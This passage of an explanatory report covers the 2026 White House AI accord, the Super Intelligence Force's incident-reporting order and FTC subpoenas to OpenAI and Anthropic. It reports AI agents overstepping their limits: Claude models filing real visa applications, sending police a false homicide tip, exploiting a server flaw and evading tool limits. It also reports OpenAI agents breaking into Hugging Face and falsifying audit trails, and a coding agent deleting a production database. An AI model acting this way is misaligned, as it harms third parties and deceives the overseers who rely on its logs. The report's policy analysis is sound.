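Amodei was less enthusiastic. He signed, but called the accord only "a start" and told reporters that the risks were "very real" and that how to address them was still under discussion. He had been publicly asking for a slowdown in AI development, and the accord's four layers contain no commitment on pace. Altman told CNBC that day that OpenAI was pacing its own progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model", but the accord did not require this of OpenAI or its competitors.

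Academics disagreed about whether the voluntary approach was enough. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord aimed to balance regulation with the freedom to innovate, including on safety. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, was wary of putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the hacking incidents and expected the consequences to grow as models improve. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, wanted legal liability, regulation and an end to the race that pushes developers into unsafe decisions.

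Pascal's objection is the hardest for the accord's supporters to answer. A company that stops a test to investigate an alarm loses time to its competitors, and under the accord only its own promise obliges it to stop. The best argument for the accord is that it was reached quickly. Six competing companies agreed on a common structure while Congress had only a discussion draft, and a later law could make that structure compulsory.

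### The Super Intelligence Force

At the signing, Trump said he would consult the industry and soon name someone to oversee the accord. He also suggested that a committee of about 10 people would "watch over the whole enterprise". On Sunday, October 4, he announced the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Vice President JD Vance and Bessent are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

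Clayton chairs the force and is one of four officials whom Trump named to lead it:

| Leader | Government position | Powers of that office over AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton | Director of National Intelligence | Coordinates the intelligence agencies; does not regulate companies |
| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the FTC, appointed in 2025 | The FTC can issue subpoenas and sue over unfair or deceptive practices |
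| Scott Kupor | Director of the Office of Personnel Management, appointed in 2025 | Manages the federal civil service; does not regulate companies |
| Emil Michael | Defense undersecretary | Influence through the military's purchases of technology |

Trump's announcement made the force responsible for coordinating the government's dealings with AI companies, civil society groups and the operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids. The force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on October 15. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), that started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle AI, with a deadline of February 12, 2027. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, run a working group on the accord. Michael is to build a system for companies to warn the government of incidents.

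A president cannot give a task force powers that Congress has not granted, so the SI Force cannot fine companies or write binding rules for them. It relies on the powers its members' agencies already have. Of the four leaders' agencies, only the FTC can compel an AI company to hand over documents. So when the force told companies on October 9 that they had to report and repair incidents, the legal threat came mainly from the FTC's existing powers.

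Clayton may also let the industry set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). He chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020, so he knows the model well. Under the SEC's supervision, an industry body called FINRA writes rules for stockbrokers and can fine them or expel them from the business. It has this power because federal law effectively requires most brokerage firms to join. No law requires AI developers to join a similar body, so unless Congress passes one, a developer could quit as soon as the rules became inconvenient. The organization would add a staff and written standards to the companies' regular meetings under the accord, but it would have only the authority its members chose to accept.

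### Early criticism of the force

The day after the announcement, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) identified gaps in the force's expertise and in its ties to its intended partners. The cybersecurity agency CISA had no visible role.

CISA's absence is odd, since one of its main jobs is helping infrastructure operators defend their systems, and a hospital or power company would normally call it about a break-in. The June order had made CISA, the NSA and the Treasury jointly responsible for the framework for testing models. Bessent represents the Treasury on the SI Force, and Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, but CISA has no obvious link to the new body.

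The complaint about expertise also has some basis. Clayton and Ferguson are lawyers, Kupor was a venture capitalist, and Michael was an executive at Uber. None of them made a career in AI research or computer security. The charter meeting partly addressed this by bringing in Cairncross's office and commissioning a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers, though neither step gave CISA a role.

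The force also wants companies to volunteer bad news early, but Ferguson, one of the members who receives it, heads the agency that can sue them over it. A company's lawyers might reasonably advise it to report as little as possible. Removing Ferguson would make companies more comfortable, but the force would lose the only leader whose agency can compel them to answer.

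## The October 9 order to report and repair incidents

Anthropic brought the Super Intelligence Force its first case on Friday, October 9, when the force was five days old. The company reported a series of incidents in which Claude models had acted on government and other systems, mostly during tests. The force said publicly that day that reporting and repairing such incidents was "not optional" for all AI companies. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called this a rare effort by the Trump administration to exert more power over AI developers.

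### Twenty visa applications

The Anthropic model that used a real form when its practice form would not load submitted 20 visa applications to the State Department, one in May and 19 in August, a department official told Curi, Caputo and Fried for *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (2026). The applications, which Hoefer describes as incomplete, were for nonimmigrant visas, the kind that tourists, students and temporary workers need. The department did not process any of them. The official also said the model had not hacked or compromised the department's systems.

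Anthropic discovered the incidents only in late September. Nobody there had noticed the May application, so nothing stopped the 19 that followed in August. The company contacted the State Department on October 8.

The official described the model only as one of Anthropic's testing models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that a different model contacted the Philadelphia police. This is plausible because the two cases arose from different assignments, but the article gives no source.

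### A false tip about a murder

The model in the Philadelphia case was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, inexpensive model that Anthropic had been selling since October 2025. Anthropic had it invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One of those pages was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, which the police department set up to gather tips from the public, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026).

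At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, Haiku filled in the tip form. It wrote that it might have information about the case and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. It asked the police to get in touch if this was relevant. Haiku had seen nobody, and the website did not include a description of the killer, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes. A person who did this would probably have committed a misdemeanor, because Pennsylvania law prohibits pretending to give the police information about an offense when one knows one has none.

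The tip never reached homicide investigators because it went to spam, not because of anything Anthropic did. The police did not explain why it went to spam, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

Anthropic said its instructions had a gap. They barred Claude from logging in, opening accounts, entering personal data, buying things or sending anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions". This explains why Haiku submitted a form, but not why it submitted a false lead in a murder case. Haiku could have picked a harmless task, and the instructions arguably prohibited the false lead as destructive.

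Much of the fault lies in the assignment. A model that makes up tasks on random live web pages, with permission to submit forms, will eventually find a form that has real consequences. Political Wire's *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (2026) quotes The New York Times describing Anthropic's agents as "acting on their own". That is only loosely true of the Philadelphia incident, because Anthropic had told Haiku to find something to do, though nobody told it to send a tip.

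Anthropic told the police about the tip on October 7. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable, pointing out that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families. They also wanted stronger safeguards to keep AI systems from affecting the city's systems without its knowledge. Police officials met Anthropic's representatives, according to *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (Rosenberg, 2026).

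The full delay was 81 days. Anthropic told the police that it had found the tip on September 28, 72 days into that period, so faster reporting could have saved nine days at most. Those nine days are still awkward for Anthropic because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the accord at the White House the day after the discovery. It isn't clear whether Amodei knew about the tip by then.

### Anthropic's report

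Late on October 9 the company published its own account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It sorted the incidents into four groups, in which Claude had:

- exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have;
- worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
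- used link-shortening services to get around limits in the tool with which it opens web pages.

Some of the cases involved websites of federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic said it had notified every agency involved and briefed the White House. The company did not name the affected organizations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. According to EconoTimes, the models had also tried to use property-map tools and other government services without authorization or payment.

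Anthropic judged that the cases it had found so far had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the break-ins it had disclosed in July and September. That is convincing for the visa applications and the tip, since the models used forms that are open to everyone, but less so for the first group, because a model that exploits even a basic flaw to run its own commands on somebody else's server has broken in. Anthropic also withheld details that outsiders would need to judge how serious the cases in that group were.

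Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Bot Mutiny quotes the company as promising to keep access off until it had confirmed that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". This addressed the right problem, because the models had been doing these things for months without anyone noticing. In December, EconoTimes reported that Anthropic had switched off some live web capabilities and narrowed access to others. Anthropic may have restored some access by then, or the EconoTimes account may be less precise.

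### The four demands

The SI Force addressed part of its statement to Anthropic and the rest to all "SI companies", its term for AI developers. Curi and colleagues published the full text. The statement's main demands were that companies disclose incidents immediately, remedy the harm, cooperate with law enforcement and prevent the same failures from happening again.

The first demand depends on the meaning of "immediately," which the force did not define. Hoefer counts at least three points from which the time could run in the Philadelphia case alone. If it runs from discovery, Anthropic told the police nine days late. If it runs from the event itself, a company can break the rule before it knows anything has happened.

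The force also did not define "incident". In September, companies and researchers were investigating tens of thousands of potential incidents, most of which were not known to have harmed anyone. Without a definition, a company would have to either report them all, overwhelming the government with trivial cases, or guess which ones the government considered serious enough to report.

The force also told Anthropic that it expected "immediate and full transparency to the entities involved and the public", but some of those entities had asked Anthropic not to name them. An organization has good reason to want anonymity while its website has an unrepaired flaw. Telling the victim at once and the public after the repair would provide transparency without drawing attention to the flaw while it could still be exploited, but the statement did not distinguish between telling victims and telling the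 public.

The force wanted Anthropic to provide "remediation services" to the affected organizations and to any Americans who had been harmed. After a data breach, such services often include free credit monitoring. It is unclear what they would involve for a police department that received one false tip and treated it as spam. The demand would matter more to the companies whose live databases Claude had entered earlier in the year. The force did not settle who would decide what a victim was owed, or whether the demand covered incidents that companies had already disclosed.

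The demand for full cooperation with federal and state law enforcement works against the demand for quick disclosure. A candid report may explain what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. Hoefer observes that this could be as useful to a prosecutor or a plaintiff as to a safety researcher. The force offered no protection to companies that came forward, and it threatened those that were slow. A company whose lawyers expect a prosecution will want time to establish exactly what happened before it writes anything down.

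Finally, the force demanded "concrete safeguards" to ensure that the failures would not recur, and expected companies to work with the owners of the affected systems. Read strictly, the demand for safeguards is more than a developer can promise, since some executives and safety researchers doubted that any company could prevent all such behavior. Anthropic's decision to cut off live internet access came close to meeting it, because a model that can't reach a live website can't submit a form there. But the company sells agents that work on the live web, so it will eventually have to test them there too.

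### "Unauthorized and fraudulent use"

The force described Anthropic's incidents as "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems", but the State Department official said that no system had been hacked and no application had been processed. Both accounts can be true, because filing a false form on a public website misuses the system without breaking into it. The official also spoke only for the State Department, while the force was describing all the incidents Anthropic had reported to it, which probably included those in which Claude had run commands on servers.

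The two adjectives fit some incidents much better than others. "Unauthorized" fits the exploited servers and the data behind a fee better than the visa and tip forms, which anyone may open. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit reasoned that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act's ban on access "without authorization" probably does not apply to websites open to the general public. Anthropic had not authorized its model to file real visa applications, but that is a separate question from whether access to the form was authorized.

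The word "fraudulent" fairly describes the Philadelphia tip, which would have led the police to believe in a witness who did not exist. It fits the visa applications less well, because fraud normally requires an intent to deceive. In Hoefer's account, the model was trying to complete a practice exercise, and nothing in it suggests that the model was trying to get anyone a visa.

The choice of words mattered because the force was about to demand remedies. "Fraud" sounds like something a company has done and should be held responsible for, which makes it too strong a word for the visa forms. Anthropic's phrase, "unintended model actions", makes the same events sound like a malfunction and leaves out the months in which Anthropic failed to check what its tests were doing.

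### What made the order binding

The administration called reporting "a critical national security obligation". The force argued that the government was responsible for protecting its systems, its sensitive information and the public, and that innovation did not excuse compromising any of them. It warned that it would not tolerate late notification or inadequate repairs.

This is a good argument for having a reporting duty, but needing information does not give the government the legal power to demand it. During the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills, arguing that a strike would endanger national defense. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that he could not do so because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power.

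The SI Force's statement cited no statute. Unlike New York's RAISE Act, it set no deadline in hours or days and named no penalty. Curi and colleagues pointed out on the day of the statement that the force had not made clear how it would enforce its demands. Aydogan (2026) repeated the point in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. Both headlines called the demand a mandate, a stronger word than the statement supports.

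The only agreement the force cited was the White House accord, which it called a "memorandum of understanding". The force told companies to "honor their obligations", but the accord is nonbinding and does not commit its signatories to report incidents to the government. The force's demands applied to every AI company, including Microsoft and Amazon, which had not signed the accord.

State law did not fill the gap. California's reporting rule covers a model that deceives its own developer, but Haiku's tip was an attempt to deceive the police.

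### Powers the government could have used

The government had binding powers over AI companies, but none imposed a general duty to report agent incidents. Lawyers at Alston & Bird, Ballard Spahr and elsewhere who wrote about the summer's break-ins focused on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The table includes the other main options.

| Power | Who holds it | What it can do | Its main limit for incident reports |
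|---|---|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Justice Department | Punish break-ins | Requires intent; does not require anyone to report |
| Section 5 of the FTC Act | FTC | Act against unfair or deceptive practices | Sets no reporting deadline for AI incidents |
| Export controls | Commerce Department | Restrict foreign access to a model | Concern transfers to foreigners, not tests at home |
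| Federal contracts | Agencies that buy AI | Make reporting a condition of a purchase | Bind only companies that sell to the government |

The administration had already used one of these powers against Anthropic in June, when the Commerce Department blocked foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within days of their release. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*, wrote that officials had reportedly found ways to bypass the models' safeguards, and that the order forced Anthropic to shut the models down. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reported that a senior official blamed the order on the company's "recklessness" in handling the vulnerabilities, which had damaged the government's trust.

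The Commerce Department had a specific power over exports, so its order was binding, unlike a voluntary request, and Anthropic had to change what it offered customers. This suggests that the administration had not relied purely on voluntary measures before October 9. Curi and colleagues described the earlier approach as voluntary "at least in name". But export controls are a clumsy way to get incident reports. The Commerce Department can attach conditions to an export license, which might include incident reports, but a company needs no license if it keeps a model in the United States and shares it with no foreigners.

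Contracts are a better fit. The Defense Department already requires many of its contractors to report cyber incidents within 72 hours of discovery, although that rule mainly protects the department's own information on contractors' systems. The government could write a similar clause for agents that escape during tests, but it would take time to negotiate and would not cover developers without government contracts.

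The federal government had ordered AI companies to report to it before. In October 2023, President Biden invoked the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to require developers of the most powerful models to share information about their training and safety tests. Critics doubted that the law gave him that authority, but he did cite a law. Trump revoked the order on the first day of his second term. Even if it had remained in force, it might not have covered these incidents, because it was aimed at the most powerful models and Haiku 4.5 is a small one.

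### A warning more than a rule

Gold reported that by October 13 the directive, the task force's first "action" (the quotation marks are Gold's), had raised questions in Washington. The text leaves open which office a company should contact, which incidents it should report and what would happen if it did not report them. On October 15 the task force took up the first question by asking Emil Michael, one of its leaders, to design a reporting process. Companies would have needed that process from the start if the October 9 statement had created a working legal duty.

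The statement is best read as a warning. More than seven weeks later, Fischer and Presta still found no clear federal duty to report. A company that ignored the force would not have broken any rule the force had made, though it might have broken another law.

Anthropic did not contest the force's authority in its report. It had little reason to, because it had already done much of what the force asked. It had contacted the affected agencies, told the police that a public report was coming, and cut off live internet access in its evaluations. Obeying the statement from then on would require Anthropic to find incidents sooner, which a reporting deadline alone could not ensure.

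A warning from this group was also hard to ignore. In late October, Anthropic filed an S-1, the document a company gives the securities regulator before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be 'Targeted' Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026) reports that the company told investors that government bodies might single it out for investigations, enforcement, licensing restrictions or visa actions against its staff. The filing attributed this risk to Anthropic's political engagement, not to its agents. But a company that expects selective enforcement has good reason to answer when the FTC chairman asks for a report, even if no law requires one.

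## The FTC investigation and the October 14 subpoenas

On October 14, five days after the Super Intelligence Force's warning, the FTC sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic as part of an investigation it had started that summer. Unlike the federal government's other demands over the agent incidents, the subpoenas could be enforced in court.

### How the investigation began

The New York Post first reported the FTC investigation on September 30, the day after the companies signed the White House accord. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reported that an FTC spokesperson confirmed the investigation that day. The agency was looking into potential safety risks from the products of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies.

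A senior official also confirmed the investigation to The Washington Post, but asked for anonymity because it was not public, according to Raw Story's *Trump admin quietly opens broad probe after handshake 'self-regulation' deal* (2026). The FTC normally refuses to discuss investigations, so two confirmations in one day suggest that it wanted people to know about this one. A likely reason, given by Raw Story, is that the investigation helped the administration argue that existing laws were enough and Congress did not need to write new ones for AI.

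Accounts differ on when the investigation started. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* dates the start only to "this summer". Walker says it began before July 21, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Others treat the investigation as a response to the incidents. Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, called it the first major US regulatory action after the reports of rogue AI.

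All of this can be true if the FTC opened the investigation in early summer and widened it as the companies disclosed more. But the early date has the weakest support, because Walker gives no source for it and describes the investigation as "weeks" old, although July 21 was already ten weeks earlier. If the date is right, OpenAI's break-in cannot have prompted the investigation, because OpenAI and Hugging Face connected the attack to OpenAI's models only on July 20. The FTC might have begun with more ordinary consumer complaints. By October the incidents were clearly a main subject of the investigation.

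### Ferguson's view of the AI companies

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson warned in September against trusting AI companies' requests for regulation. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had just called for a slowdown in AI development and for an exemption from antitrust law, which would otherwise stop competitors from agreeing to slow down. At Georgetown University on September 15, Ferguson said that a company asking for both new rules and an exemption set off "all of my alarm bells". He thought the rules would be "barriers to entry" that protected the leading companies. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) notes that Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

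He went further at a Reuters event in Austin on September 25, saying the easiest way for incumbents to escape competition was to get Washington to help them build "a wall and a moat" around their technology. According to Walker, he also accused AI companies of trying to panic Americans into demanding such rules.

Ferguson has a point about incentives. The same paperwork is harder for a small company to afford than for a large one, and an agreement among the market leaders to slow down would look a lot like a cartel. But the existing state laws in California and New York fine only large developers, so the incumbents carry most of the burden.

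The charge of stirring up panic is weaker still. Hugging Face announced its own break-in before OpenAI said anything, and OpenAI cancelled a model that it had planned to sell. Companies don't usually give up sales to frighten the public. Amodei could be sincerely worried about AI and also stand to gain from the rules he wants. If so, Congress should look hard at who would pay for each rule, but his potential gain is no reason to doubt the incidents. The FTC also couldn't easily sue over the lobbying, because the courts give companies broad protection when they petition the government, even when they do it to hurt competitors.

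Ferguson accused the companies of exaggerating the danger to lawmakers while his agency was investigating whether they had misled consumers about it. The two allegations seem at odds, but both could be true, since a company may speak differently to lawmakers and consumers. Amodei had warned that AI agents might be able to shut down the internet in as little as six months, and an FTC lawyer could compare that warning with Anthropic's advertising.

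Ferguson favored trying existing laws before passing new ones. His predecessor Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, had also called for enforcing existing law against AI companies, according to Common Dreams' *AI Firms Can and Must Face Liability for 'Dangerous, Unvetted Products'* (2026).

He also objected to describing agents as if they were people. Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* quotes his argument that when somebody tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. Brinsa's *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (2026) reports that Ferguson also claimed in Austin that companies had blamed models for escaping their control, but audit trails later showed that the models were following instructions.

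METR found otherwise at OpenAI, where the agents knew that attacking Hugging Face was outside their assignments. The agents had also falsified some of the audit trails, which made the trails less reliable than Ferguson assumed.

A case that Brinsa describes suggests a better version of the argument, in which a company is responsible for the access it gives an agent, whether or not the agent follows instructions. In April, a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent broke its written safety rules, but it used an access key it had found in an unrelated file, and the cloud provider's platform did not require confirmation of the deletion. OpenAI would struggle to avoid responsibility under this standard, because it had told its agents to hack, switched off their filters and left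 them a route to the internet.

Zweifel-Keegan thinks Ferguson's remarks on audit trails amount to "a de facto federal standard" for the logs that companies must keep. A few conference remarks are weak support for that claim. Brinsa is more cautious, noting that no rule, statute or court decision yet supports the chairman's view.

### What the FTC demanded

Axios was the first to report the subpoenas, early on October 15. Most public information about them comes from one unnamed person who spoke to Curi for *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). The FTC confirmed much less, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

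| Point | Basis |
|---|---|
| The FTC subpoenaed both companies | FTC spokesperson |
| It wants information on potential consumer protection violations | FTC spokesperson and the unnamed source |
| Each demand runs to more than 50 pages | Axios; no confirmation from the FTC |
| The demands cover security incidents and safeguards | Axios; no confirmation from the FTC |
| They also cover marketing materials and privacy policies | Unnamed source |
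| Other AI organizations will receive demands later | Unnamed source |
| The FTC plans to make top executives testify | Unnamed source |

CBS News repeated some of the details about the documents but credited Axios for them, so its story does not independently confirm them. At least one of the source's predictions came true when the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on October 26, as Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

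If the list of documents is accurate, it suggests that the FTC wants to compare what the companies promised customers with what was happening inside their tests. Advertising and privacy policies would be of little use in an investigation only into how the agents got out.

The other organizations probably include METR. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) cites a CBS report that the FTC planned to request information from METR, while Zweifel-Keegan lists METR among the targets of the investigation. A request for information seems more plausible, because METR is a nonprofit and the FTC Act mostly covers organizations that work for their own profit or their members'. The FTC can still demand evidence from almost anyone who holds it, and METR had reviewed transcripts of what OpenAI's agents did.

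### How a civil investigative demand works

The subpoenas were civil investigative demands (CIDs), which the FTC uses to gather evidence before it decides whether to sue. A CID can require documents, written answers or testimony under oath. The procedure comes from the FTC Act and the agency's own rules:

1. **Authorization.** The commissioners pass a resolution that describes the subject of the investigation, and one of them has to sign each demand. They cannot hand that job to their staff. In November 2023 the FTC passed a ten-year resolution on AI products and services, which allows new demands without a new vote. It has not said whether the October demands rely on it.
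2. **Service.** The FTC delivers the demand, which must describe the conduct under investigation, name the law that may apply and set a date for the response.
3. **Negotiation.** The company's lawyers must meet the FTC's staff within 14 days. They usually argue about how many people's email the company has to search and how quickly. Staff can narrow the demand or extend the deadline.
4. **Petition.** A company that still objects can ask the commissioners to narrow or cancel the demand. It has 20 days from service, or until the response date if that comes sooner. It may raise only objections that it already raised with the staff. The petition normally becomes public.
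5. **Enforcement.** If the company loses and still refuses, the FTC has to ask a federal district court to order compliance. A company that disobeys the court's order can be in contempt.

A company therefore pays no fine for ignoring an FTC demand until a judge becomes involved. But judges rarely refuse to enforce the agency's demands. Under *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the FTC has to show only that the investigation is within its authority, that the demand is not too vague and that the information is reasonably relevant. OpenAI could not avoid answering by arguing that it had done nothing unfair, because the purpose of the demand is to find out whether it had.

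If the FTC served the demands on October 14 and did not extend the deadline, the time to petition ran out on November 3 at the latest. Companies often prefer not to file because they would be asking the agency that issued the demand to withdraw it, and because the petition would make the investigation public. Publicity mattered less here, since the FTC had already announced the investigation.

The FTC's commissioners offer less protection against a political investigation than they once did. Trump dismissed the two Democratic commissioners in March 2025. A Supreme Court decision has since left the FTC as beholden to the White House as the Justice Department, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities*. Ferguson also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, which threatened the companies on October 9.

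Courts can block FTC demands. In August 2025, a federal judge blocked one to Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors conservative media, after finding that the agency was probably retaliating for the group's reporting. The FTC appealed. Anthropic told investors that it feared selective enforcement, so it might make the same argument. That argument would be hard to win because Anthropic itself had announced that its models broke into other companies' systems, and the FTC had sent the same kind of demand to OpenAI.

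The demands could reveal why OpenAI's staff let testing continue despite the warnings from May to early July, which is the largest gap in the public record. METR did not examine that question, but the FTC can ask for the emails in which the staff made that decision. The public may not see the answers for a long time, because the law keeps material from a CID confidential unless it becomes public in a case. The FTC may share the material with other law enforcement agencies that agree to keep it confidential.

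### Earlier inquiries into AI companies

The FTC had already sent OpenAI a CID in July 2023. In about 20 pages, the agency asked whether ChatGPT had harmed consumers through false statements about real people or through poor data security. Some questions concerned a bug that had shown some users other people's chat titles and payment details. The FTC has not announced a lawsuit, a settlement or the end of that investigation.

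In September 2025 the FTC began a study of companion chatbots and their effects on children and teenagers. It sent orders to seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI but not Anthropic, under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the agency compel information for research. According to Fortune (2024), such a study usually ends in a report, sometimes years later, but the FTC can also use the information to open or support an investigation. The agency does not appear to have published a report on companion chatbots before the October subpoenas.

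Anthropic and OpenAI had answered orders for another such study, on the partnerships between AI developers and large technology companies. The FTC opened it in January 2024 and published a staff report a year later. Ferguson, then a commissioner, found most of the report useful but objected to a section in which he thought the staff had speculated about future harm to competition. He wrote that the government should give the AI industry "the space to realize its full potential".

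None of the three inquiries led to charges against an AI developer. A 50-page demand shows that the FTC is serious about getting documents, but it may not lead to a lawsuit.

### Was the Hugging Face break-in an unfair practice?

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair practices and deceptive ones, and each has its own test. A practice is unfair if:

- it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers;
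- consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury;
- benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

Under Section 5, the FTC does not have to prove that the company meant any harm, which is a large advantage over the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, worried that agents could do things that would be crimes for a human while "no one could be liable" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Section 5 addresses part of that worry because liability depends on what the company did and the effects of its conduct.

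The FTC has not accused anyone of unfairness over the break-ins. The following example only illustrates how the test might apply to OpenAI and Hugging Face.

The practice at issue would be running agents with their filters off, on a network that OpenAI had reason to think they could escape. The closest precedent is *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), in which a federal appeals court let the FTC sue the hotel group Wyndham for poor security after hackers broke into its computers three times and stole customers' card details. Unlike Wyndham, OpenAI could not attribute the damage to criminals, because the intruders were its own agents.

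**Injury.** The agents took credentials and private data, and Hugging Face had to investigate and repair its systems. But the FTC's policy is to ignore trivial or speculative harm, and nobody has reported that the agents sold the data or that anyone lost money as a result. The agency could argue that the risk of harm was enough, since the test also covers practices "likely" to cause injury. OpenAI would answer that the agents were looking for clues to a test and had no use for the data.

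The FTC could probably show that Hugging Face and its users couldn't reasonably have avoided the harm, since neither knew that the test was taking place. Better security at Hugging Face might have stopped the agents, but a company can't reasonably be expected to plan for agents escaping from another company's test.

**Benefits.** Hacking tests are useful because developers need to know how dangerous a model is before they sell it. A sealed test would have provided nearly all of the same benefit as the leaky one, though OpenAI would have lost some time and money. OpenAI would find it hardest to defend its decision to resume testing in July, days after agents had taken over the package service.

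Ferguson's record is no great obstacle to the investigation. In 2024 he dissented when the FTC acted against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. He argued that the FTC had to prove a substantial injury that consumers could not avoid, and that it should not punish a company merely because other people might misuse its product. The FTC withdrew its order against Rytr in December 2025, when he was chairman. His objections have less force in the Hugging Face case, because the break-in actually happened and there was no outside user to blame.

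### Victims who were not customers

The harder problem is whether Hugging Face counts as a "consumer". The FTC mostly protects people who buy things from the company it is suing. Hugging Face had bought nothing from OpenAI in connection with the test. If anything, OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face.

The law does not strictly require a sale. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), the Ninth Circuit ruled against a website that let users create checks without properly verifying that they controlled the accounts. Fraudsters used the site to take money from people who had never dealt with it, and the court still found an unfair practice. The Ninth Circuit's rulings bind federal judges in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based.

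Those strangers were still ordinary consumers and businesses who had lost money. Hugging Face is less clearly among those the FTC protects. The agency told the Senate in its *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) that it protects small businesses, but investors valued Hugging Face at $4.5 billion in 2023. The FTC would do better to rely on people who store their work on the platform. It would need to find out whose private data the agents copied, which is one good reason to demand the documents.

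The FTC would have the most trouble applying the unfairness test to the incidents that most directly affected the government, because the State Department, the SEC and the Philadelphia police are not consumers in any ordinary sense. Services Australia is not one either, although the FTC can act on harm abroad if important parts of the conduct took place in the United States.

A much smaller incident, in which OpenAI's agents posted 53 images from its own ChatGPT users online, fits better. The users had no way to prevent it, and OpenAI had a privacy policy that described what it would do with their data. The FTC has brought many cases of that kind.

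On September 29, a public interest law group sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, accusing it of "knowingly employing an unfair business practice", according to Walker. Only the FTC can enforce Section 5, so private groups have to rely on other laws, such as state bans on unfair practices.

### When a safety claim is deceptive

The deception test avoids much of this trouble because it protects the people who heard the claim, whether or not anyone suffered a break-in. A statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning it would probably affect their choices.

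Brinsa (2026) argues in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* that the FTC could use companies' published safety statements against them. These statements include system cards, in which developers report how they tested a model. In a hypothetical case, a company tells business customers on its website that it tests all its agents in environments with no internet access, but a contractor's setup error leaves some environments connected, and nobody notices for three months.

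The claim would be false, and a reasonable customer could not check it. The company's honest belief in the claim would not be a defense, because neither deception nor unfairness depends on intent. The FTC also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, so the company would have to show what it had done to verify that the environments were closed.

The main dispute would probably be over whether the claim was material. The FTC presumes that a company's express claims matter to buyers, but the company can try to prove otherwise. A business about to give an agent its passwords has good reason to care how the developer contains its agents, but someone who uses a chatbot to plan dinners probably doesn't. If the FTC brought such a case over the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI could also point out that customers bought models with safeguards on, while the agents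 that broke in had theirs switched off.

A statement like "We take safety seriously" is too vague to prove false. Saying nothing is usually safe too, unless the omission makes something else the company said misleading. A company that published a long account of its successful safety tests but left out a break-in during one of them would be in a weaker position than one that published nothing. This gives companies a reason to say less about safety, even though the White House was demanding full transparency.

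Anthropic made a false statement of almost exactly this kind to Claude, in the instructions for its hacking tests, but Section 5 protects consumers, not AI models. The instructions could still be useful evidence of what Anthropic's staff believed, and the FTC could then ask what the company had told customers based on that belief.

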